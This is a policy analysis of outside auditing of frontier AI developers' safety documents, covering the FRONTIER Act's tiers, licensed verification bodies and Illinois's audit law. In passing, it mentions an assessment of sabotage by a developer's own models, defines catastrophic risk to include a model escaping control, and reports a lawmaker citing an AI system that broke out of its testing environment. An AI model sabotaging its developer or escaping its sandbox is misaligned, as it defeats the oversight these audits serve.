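# Should smaller AI developers face less independent checking of their safety documents?

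## What is checked, and what makes a check independent

Companies that build advanced AI models publish documents about the models' dangers and the safeguards against them. Outsiders have mostly checked these documents only when the company invited them to. Laws and bills from 2025 and 2026 have begun to require such checks, and several base the requirement on the developer's size, measured by computing power, spending or revenue.

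Suppose two developers each publish a claim that their newest model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. One has billions of dollars in revenue, and the other has forty employees and almost no income. If the two models are equally capable, a false claim is about as dangerous from either firm, and readers have the same grounds for doubt. But the same outside review would take a far larger share of the small firm's money and of its managers' time.

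Size is also hard to define. One measure lawmakers favour is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For ordinary language models, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes just over 10^26 FLOP. Under the US laws and bills, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", so a start-up can become one on investors' money before it has any revenue.

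The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model carries "systemic risk". The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for such models explain, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they wrote it with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Compute is also an imperfect proxy for capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that reinforcement learning (later training by trial and reward) and extra computing when a model answers have both become more important, and that a count of the initial training run misses them.

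### The documents, and what a reader cannot see

A safety framework is a developer's own written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may sign as a way of meeting the AI Act, lists in detail what a framework should contain. A signatory defines levels of risk and justifies where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. It describes the safeguards each level would require, estimates when its models will reach the next level, and assigns responsibility within the company.

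In a model report, the developer explains why it judges a single model's risks acceptable, describes the safeguards and their known limits, and supplies any available reports from outside evaluators or a justification for having used none. Both documents depend on a risk assessment, in which the developer identifies how a model could cause grave harm, tests for it, estimates the danger and compares the result with the limits in the framework. Developers sometimes publish an assessment of one risk separately, as Anthropic did for sabotage by its own models.

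The public sees only part of this. Under the EU code, the regulator gets the framework unredacted and the model report with almost no redactions. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risk. The developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose commercial secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, a reader then cannot establish the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could itself help them do it. Even extensive testing of the public product reveals little about a system that the company uses only internally.

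Privileged access can close some of these gaps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of one safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Such checks are still uncommon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports limited outside assessment of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standardised external audit exists.

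### Compliance and adequacy

An outsider can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, which is called compliance assurance. They can also check whether the framework would be good enough if the developer followed it exactly, which is called adequacy assurance.

Anthropic's commitment to a roughly annual third-party review is an example of compliance assurance. The company limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Within that limit, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran the tests it had promised without assessing whether those tests would catch a dangerous model.

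That evaluation, which graded the commitments in published frameworks, is an example of adequacy assurance. On external audit, it gave 90% to G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, 75% to Anthropic, and 10% each to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Grading from published text can identify a missing safeguard but can't confirm that a promised one exists.

A developer may pass a compliance check because it promised little. Homewood and colleagues warn that some commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of behaviour, which turns the review into box-ticking. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative". Judging whether commitments are adequate is harder than checking compliance, and Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has yet produced generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. Without a written standard, a reviewer who wants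 to please the developer has more room to do so, so independence probably matters more for judging adequacy than for checking compliance with precise rules.

### From self-assessment to government examination

Most rules still leave the check to the developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and count in both groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessment can confirm a company's claims or supplement its expertise "where appropriate". A developer's own staff know the model best, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

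Internal audit gives the check to people who did not build the model, but keeps it under the company's control. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive reports directly to the board, ranks the company's risks and proposes a plan of audits, which the board approves. The auditors then examine the model tests, the security and monitoring systems, or how the company decides on a release. An in-house team can see very sensitive material because nothing has to leave the company's protected systems.

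A small firm can outsource internal audit instead of employing such a team. The British digital bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced internal audit in 2018, moved to a mixture, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. But the company pays the auditors either way, and those who come from its technical teams may have to examine controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues see a need for cooling-off periods in such cases. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. That seems right, since a public that distrusts a company's board has little reason to be reassured by its internal audit. The board itself can still learn a lot from internal audit about whether staff follow the rules.

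A hired outside auditor works for another organisation under a contract with the developer. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of candidate and find none that is strong in every respect. The big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but know little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR know frontier AI but know little about compliance reviews, so a joint team may do better than either. Much also depends on the contract. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like privileges, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) already reports tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

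An independent verification organization, or IVO, is an outside body that the state licenses or designates to assess AI developers or models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use one. Licensing allows a public authority to set entry requirements, inspect the reviewer's work and withdraw its status, but it does not determine who hires the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and if one agency refused a top rating, the bank could go to another.

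A government examiner doesn't need an invitation or a fee from the developer. Under draft EU rules analysed by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the Commission's powers would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the infrastructure hosting them, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. However, Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. Officials can also come under political pressure, which is one reason Kalkar and colleagues consider shielding even the body that licenses reviewers from changes of government.

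### The parts of independence

These kinds of reviewer can't be neatly ranked by independence, because an outside auditor whom the developer picks, pays and can drop next year may be under more pressure than an internal auditor backed by a determined board. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as evaluators being able to use their own judgement about methods and results, and to communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. It also requires that evaluators have the means to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. That freedom depends on several arrangements, each of which a law can set separately.

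The most familiar questions about a reviewer's independence are who chooses the reviewer and who pays. A reviewer who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. But a company can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires a "skilled person" to review a financial firm, the firm always pays, but the authority can appoint the reviewer itself. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI developers pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and that a separately governed administrator select and pay the reviewer.

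Other financial ties can bias a reviewer whom somebody else has chosen. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under review, and would keep audit work separate from consulting. They also want no auditor to depend heavily on one client. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which may be too strict for an industry with so few frontier developers. On this point the small developer may have an advantage: its fee is a minor part of a large auditor's income, so its threat to go elsewhere carries little weight. (A one-person consultancy is another matter.)

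A check's independence also depends on what the reviewer may see. A reviewer who reads only files the developer selects can vouch for little beyond those files. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding material. Taking part in a test doesn't guarantee access either. In a 2025 international testing exercise on AI agents, Adan and colleagues report, researchers from Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. It is unknown whether the researchers could have repeated the evaluation on their own.

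It also matters who receives the finished report. If it goes only to the managers who commissioned it, they can suppress it. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full text to the company and to the body that licenses the reviewer, and publishing a short statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. Homewood and colleagues include a much weaker option, in which the company only acknowledges that a review took place.

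Finally, a check's independence depends on who can end the reviewer's role. A developer seldom needs to dismiss an evaluator who relies on voluntary access, because it can decline to give that evaluator access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues think this risk may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, has some protection against dismissal. A trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must consent before one ends, although the trust still relies on Meta for money. An IVO can lose its role if an authority withdraws its licence. Kalkar and colleagues would have that authority inspect samples of the IVO's work and act on serious or repeated defects.

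### Scaling the duty to the developer

Scope, depth and frequency are separate from independence. A highly independent reviewer can do very little. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a big accounting firm reads documents about how the company intends to govern itself, at no fixed interval. An internal team, by contrast, might watch live systems continuously. Brundage and colleagues grade the depth of reviews in four AI Assurance Levels, which reflect how much the auditor takes on trust. Ordinary internal audits typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues rate governance reviews as the cheapest and reviews of the model itself as the most expensive, with results that go out of date fastest.

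A reviewer with a narrow scope can still be independent, but only if someone other than the developer sets that scope. If a statute limits the review to cybersecurity, the public learns less, but the developer hasn't influenced the result, as it would if it set the same limit because it feared the other findings.

Lawmakers who want a lighter burden on small developers can exempt them, accept a less independent reviewer, narrow the review, require it less often, or subsidise it. Exemption saves the most money, but it leaves readers with only the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues see a case for some relief, since a start-up that cannot manage even a basic audit might abandon its product. They also warn that auditing only some firms exposes the public to the weakest firms in the industry and puts those that do pay for audits at a disadvantage.

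Accepting a less independent reviewer keeps some check in place but changes whom the reader has to trust. The EU code lets the supervisory board of a small or medium-sized signatory carry out the periodic assessment that larger signatories assign to an internal audit function, with outside help as appropriate. A narrower or less frequent review keeps the outside reviewer and reduces the work, but only up to a point. Managers must still negotiate terms and lawyers oversee what the company hands over, and Homewood and colleagues observe that some of the costs do not vary with the scope of the review. These fixed costs are hardest on the smallest firms.

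A subsidy changes only who pays for a review, not the reviewer or the review itself. The International Accord, an agreement on safety in garment factories, charges the brands that sign it on a sliding scale, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar fees for AI developers. The forty-person company would then have the same reviewer as its rival with billions in revenue but pay less.

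## The FRONTIER Act: a stricter reviewer for the largest developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the forty-person company would need no outside reviewer, while its rival with billions in revenue would face two kinds of outside review. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Congress has not passed it, and Trahan has since begun revising it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. In the top tier, a developer's reviewer would have a harder question to answer and would hold a government licence that it could lose.

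### Who falls into which tier

The bottom tier is based on training compute alone and covers every frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, which partly answers Brundage and colleagues' objection to compute counts, but it still excludes the compute a model uses when answering.

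The other two tiers depend on a frontier developer's revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Developers in the middle tier, "large frontier developers", had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. Those in the top tier, "very large frontier developers", had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The middle tier therefore starts at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year. Most people would call a company of that size small only in comparison with its largest competitors.

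A company must meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier. A start-up that has spent $4 billion but sold almost nothing stays in the bottom tier, however dangerous its model. A profitable retailer that trains one frontier model for $900 million also stays there. Security and evaluation count towards total spending, so a developer that tests its models heavily reaches the spending thresholds slightly sooner.

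The revenue and spending of affiliates also count, which stops a large technology company from keeping its AI laboratory in a lower tier by making it a separate company. However, the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is presumably a drafting error.

Each tier's duties add to those of the tier below. A bottom-tier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, within 72 hours. The transparency report must include the results of any risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework and the extent to which third parties took part. But a bottom-tier developer doesn't have to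 have a framework or involve third parties, so it can comply by truthfully reporting that there were no such assessments and no third-party involvement. The main protection for readers is a ban on knowingly false or misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation.

Middle-tier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department. About every three months, they send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Top-tier developers do all of this and also retain an IVO.

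### The auditor and the IVO

The two reviewers work on different terms.

| | Middle tier: annual auditor | Top tier: licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer, from any competent firm | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Payment | Developer may pay, but not according to the results | No rule in the bill; left to regulation |
| Other financial ties | Neither may have a financial interest in the other | IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
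| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Limits on access | Developer may restrict notes and copies and require on-site reading | Limits must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the report must disclose material ones |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| First recipient of the report | The developer | The developer and the government, simultaneously |
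| Protection from dismissal | None | None |

A top-tier developer still chooses its own IVO, though from a shorter list. The bill requires it to have an IVO but not to keep the same one, so if it found one too demanding, it could switch to another, as banks could with rating agencies before 2008.

Surprisingly, the bill's own financial rules are stricter for the middle tier. The part on IVOs contains neither the ban on fees that depend on results nor the ban on financial interests. Instead, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write regulations on these matters. The regulations would probably include similar bans, since the bill directs the Under Secretary to secure the IVOs' "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

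That standard is broader than the middle tier's because it covers the whole industry, not just one client. A firm that earned most of its income from consulting for other AI companies could still audit a middle-tier developer, but it would struggle to get an IVO licence. A strict Under Secretary might also exclude useful evaluators such as METR, which know frontier models partly because they work closely with the companies that build them.

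IVOs reviewing the top tier would find it hard to avoid depending on individual clients. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, expects it to cover only a "handful" of companies. An IVO that reviewed two of them might earn half its fees from each, far above the 10% or 15% limits common in other fields.

### Judging whether safeguards are good enough

The annual auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and explains any material deviations. The auditor also examines internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out.

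The IVO provides adequacy assurance by judging whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

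Suppose there is only one possible catastrophe, with probability *p* and harm *H*, and the model's expected benefit is *B*. The safeguards are acceptable if *B* > *p* × *H*. With a benefit of $20 billion and a harm of $1 trillion, the model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. If a second IVO expects half the benefit, the limit falls to 1%. Nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely, so two honest reviewers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The developer also has a strong incentive to present an optimistic forecast of the benefits.

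The Under Secretary could narrow this discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments. But an IVO would still have more room than a compliance auditor to please its client, so it needs more independence.

The same argument doesn't justify exempting middle-tier developers from an adequacy check. The bill partly makes up for the missing check by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that middle-tier frameworks must meet these requirements. If the minimum were demanding enough, a developer could not pass its audit by promising almost nothing. But no outsider would have to judge whether that minimum suited the developer's particular models.

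### Access, and who reads the report

Both reviewers are entitled to access to the unredacted documents, staff and systems they reasonably need, but the conditions the developer may attach differ. In the middle tier, the developer can forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove anything, and can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The permitted reasons include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. These precautions make sense for a file on biological weapons, but an auditor without notes will struggle to compare a document with one read the week before.

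In the top tier, the developer's conditions must be narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limitation in its report. A middle-tier auditor describes the kind of information it reviewed but has no express duty to list what it couldn't see. A reader of a middle-tier audit might therefore never learn that the developer had kept the auditor away from a relevant system.

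An auditor delivers its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. An IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so managers cannot press for changes to the finished report before the government sees it. They might still press for changes to a draft, since the bill doesn't forbid an IVO from showing them one.

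Redactions in the public version of an IVO's report may go no further than is reasonably necessary. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted in to receive the reports, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad. The bill sets up no such procedure for the annual audit.

### What the licence adds

To get a licence, an organisation submits a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will decide on corrective action, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. An IVO may subcontract specialised work but remains fully responsible for it. The middle tier's auditor needs only demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, and the developer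 judges that competence when it hires the auditor.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if it loses its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if the IVO's methods become obsolete or it breaches its statutory duties. Most unusually, an IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to have had acceptable safeguards. It can keep the licence only by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure resulted from the developer's refusal to apply that remedy.

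This gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news, since an IVO that overlooks a weakness to keep one client risks losing all of them. It may also encourage an IVO to recommend every conceivable precaution so that it can defend itself later. The threat works only if someone else discovers the failure. It could be difficult to prove that the safeguards were unacceptable when the dispute is over how large a model's benefits are likely to be.

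Lawsuits would add little pressure on an IVO. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the injured person or their representative would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the applicable rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. If a model destroyed $5 billion of property but injured nobody, the property's owners would have no claim against the IVO even if it had lied in its report, although the IVO could lose its licence.

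Without the immunity, few organisations might take on the work, because liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator. But the bill protects only licensed IVOs. An auditor of a middle-tier developer could still face ordinary lawsuits, and might charge more to cover the risk or decline the job. Prices could then rise for developers with less money but not for the richest ones.

Revocation is also a weaker threat if the country has only two or three IVOs, because removing one could leave several developers without a reviewer. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, study this market every year. The study would count the licensed IVOs and assess their capacity, the barriers to entry and any threats to their independence from the industry. It would cover only IVOs, so Congress would learn nothing from it about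 the supply or independence of middle-tier auditors.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill because it licenses competing organisations and lets them improve their methods instead of writing one method into law. That flexibility is valuable because tests quickly become outdated. However, as long as developers choose their own reviewers, competition could also reward leniency, and the licence would have to counteract that.

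### One developer's path through the tiers

Suppose the July text became law on 1 January 2027, and a start-up called Larkspur began training its first frontier model that spring. Larkspur would enter the bottom tier the day training began. Suppose it then released the model in October with a transparency report, and in December found good evidence that someone had stolen the weights. It would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary.

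As of 1 January 2030, Larkspur has spent $1.2 billion over the previous 36 months but earned only $45 million, so it is still in the bottom tier. It repeats the calculation on the first day of every month. On 1 April 2030 its revenue total passes $50 million, and it has 90 days, until 30 June, to publish a framework, retain an auditor and register. After that date it may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration.

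Because developers must have a framework and hire an auditor by the same deadline, the first auditor may have only a few weeks of compliance to examine. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

Four years later Larkspur's 36-month revenue is $7 billion, and on 1 September 2034 its spending total reaches $10 billion. It now has until 30 November to retain an IVO. The IVO decides how often to report but must do so at least every six months, so its first report should arrive by the end of May 2035.

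If the report arrives on 1 May and recommends changes, Larkspur has until 15 May to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 May, Larkspur must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with that opinion, and publish the redacted report. The yearly compliance audit continues alongside this review, and no clause stops Larkspur from hiring the same organisation for both.

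Between reports, the IVO must submit a supplemental report within seven days if new information undermines an earlier favourable finding. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

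The Secretary could suspend a model from any of the three tiers, but only a top-tier developer has an IVO with a duty to raise the alarm. While Larkspur was in the bottom tier, the government would have had to rely on Larkspur's own incident reports and on tips from the public.

Under the bill's list of penalties, a top-tier developer would not commit an offence by declining to follow the IVO's recommendations. It would have to report its decision, and the IVO's opinion of it, to the government. The next step in the bill is the emergency power, which applies only once a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom wants Congress to give the government tools to press companies to close gaps earlier.

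Companies already above the top thresholds in 2027 would have longer before they had to retain an IVO. Their duty would begin a year after the Commerce Department first licensed an IVO with room for a client. If the department issued its licensing rules on the last permitted day, 30 June 2027, and granted the first such licence on 1 January 2028, these companies would have until 1 January 2029, a year after they would need a compliance auditor. If no organisation ever qualified for a licence, the duty to retain an IVO would never begin.

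### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of inflation, the cost of training, and advances in algorithms and hardware. Inflation is a reason to raise the money thresholds, while more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a new method halved the operations needed to reach a given level of capability, a company could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 5 × 10^25. It would then have no obligations under the bill, and only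 Congress could bring it back under the requirements.

The rule protects small developers from an official who might extend expensive duties to them without a vote in Congress. But it probably protects too many of them, because a given AI capability becomes cheaper over time.

### Support, objections and a rival draft

The sponsors present the tiers as a way to regulate dangerous models without burdening start-ups. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Franklin argues that linking coverage to large AI investments lets "smaller innovators" spend their time on technology instead of paperwork. Obernolte stresses clear rules and American leadership in AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cites an advanced AI system that broke out of its developer's testing environment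 the week of the announcement.

Franklin's description fits the audits better than the whole bill. A start-up with no revenue would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents if it crossed the compute threshold.

OpenAI supports the bill's most demanding requirement, independent assessment of the largest developers. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers this, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate of this kind, though it has not endorsed the bill as a whole. OpenAI would almost certainly fall into the top tier, so it is backing a requirement that would apply to itself as well as its largest rivals.

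In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers the bill better than the discussion draft released in June, but objects to its override of state laws and its lack of any channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew that the developer had misled its auditor would have no special route for reporting it.

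Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill among a few congressional offices before Politico made it public on 16 October 2026. CNA reports in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department under the draft instead of obtaining a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, as under the FRONTIER Act, but the department would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

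Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators need approval to get a licence and can lose it later, whereas registration alone just gives the government a list of evaluators. But licensing also gives an official considerable power over who may review whom, which a hostile administration could misuse.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, judged Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, in a comparison quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock's main criticisms are that the draft grants almost no rulemaking power and gives more limited authority to stop a model. Bullock thinks the draft improves on the Act by specifying that auditors work on a continuing basis and by including better provisions on their access to information. Continuity would address one of the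 FRONTIER Act's gaps if it made a reviewer harder to replace. Mowshowitz is much harsher, arguing that the draft gives up important state laws in exchange for transparency with little enforcement.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would revise the provisions on state law. In the statement, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says states should keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators.

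### State law and the bill's prospects

The dispute over state law matters a good deal to small developers because the July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic risk in transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bar targets laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law includes an audit duty. The bar would protect every company that builds AI models, including those that the federal bill leaves without an auditor. In its early years, Larkspur would have had no federal audit, and no state could have required one.

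On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A state audit requirement for bottom-tier developers would seem to qualify easily, since the July text requires no audit of them. It would be harder to compare a state's broad yearly audit with a narrower federal review every six months.

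Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text would follow, but it had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision could also change the tiers or the rules for IVOs.

Congress has taken few formal steps on the bill so far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and same-day referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the bill could join a package eligible for a December floor vote. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft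 AI bill would let Washington block?*.

Unless Congress passes the bill in December, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Democratic majority in the House has been more reluctant to override state law. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

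## State laws in Illinois, California and Massachusetts

If the FRONTIER Act lapses in January, Illinois will have the only American law that makes frontier developers hire an outsider to audit how they manage catastrophic risk. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York regulate the same group of developers without requiring an audit. The Massachusetts Senate has voted for stricter rules.

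### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires only large frontier developers to have an auditor. A frontier developer, defined by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Spending doesn't affect whether Illinois requires an auditor. The retailer that trains one frontier model for $900 million, and would stay in the federal bill's bottom tier, would need an auditor in Illinois if its sales passed $500 million. If Larkspur's revenue rose from $300 million in 2031 to $900 million in 2032, Illinois would class it as large from 1 January 2033 and require an auditor 90 days later, on 1 April. Its deadline under the federal bill would have been 30 June 2030, almost three years earlier. No developer needs an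 auditor in Illinois before 1 January 2028.

The developer picks the auditor, who must meet the same requirements as in the federal bill's middle tier: proven competence in frontier model safety, no financial interest on either side and no fee that depends on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify an auditor. It also doesn't limit how long one auditor may serve the same client, and nothing stops the developer from replacing an auditor it dislikes.

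The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, whether that framework addresses ten listed subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally, and whether the developer has published what the Act requires. But the audit is still compliance assurance, because the developer only has to describe its "approach" to each subject. A developer with a weak approach to securing its weights could pass by describing it accurately and following it.

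The report covers compliance, deviations and internal controls, as in the federal bill. It also names everyone who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and describes their methods. The lead auditor signs it. Readers can check who the auditors were, which matters when no public body has approved them.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what it shows them too. The federal bill is stricter here, since it would give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. In Illinois, an official who suspects that a redaction hides a bad finding has only the developer's explanation for the redaction. The developer must keep the full report while the model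 is deployed and for five years afterward, so an investigator might later obtain it through a court.

A large developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible. The federal bill's maximum is $1 million per day. A large developer would probably worry more about the published report than about the fine.

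### Below the Illinois line

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a safety framework or an auditor. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that lists its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. None of this information concerns danger, while even the federal bill's bottom tier would require the results of any risk assessments made under a framework.

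The small developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If Larkspur discovered in December 2027 that someone had stolen its weights, it would have to tell the federal government under the federal bill, but it would not have to report the theft in Illinois unless someone was injured or killed as a result.

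Two further duties give readers of a small developer's safety documents some protection. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It also may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities. Without an outside reviewer, these employees may be the only people able to contradict the company's account.

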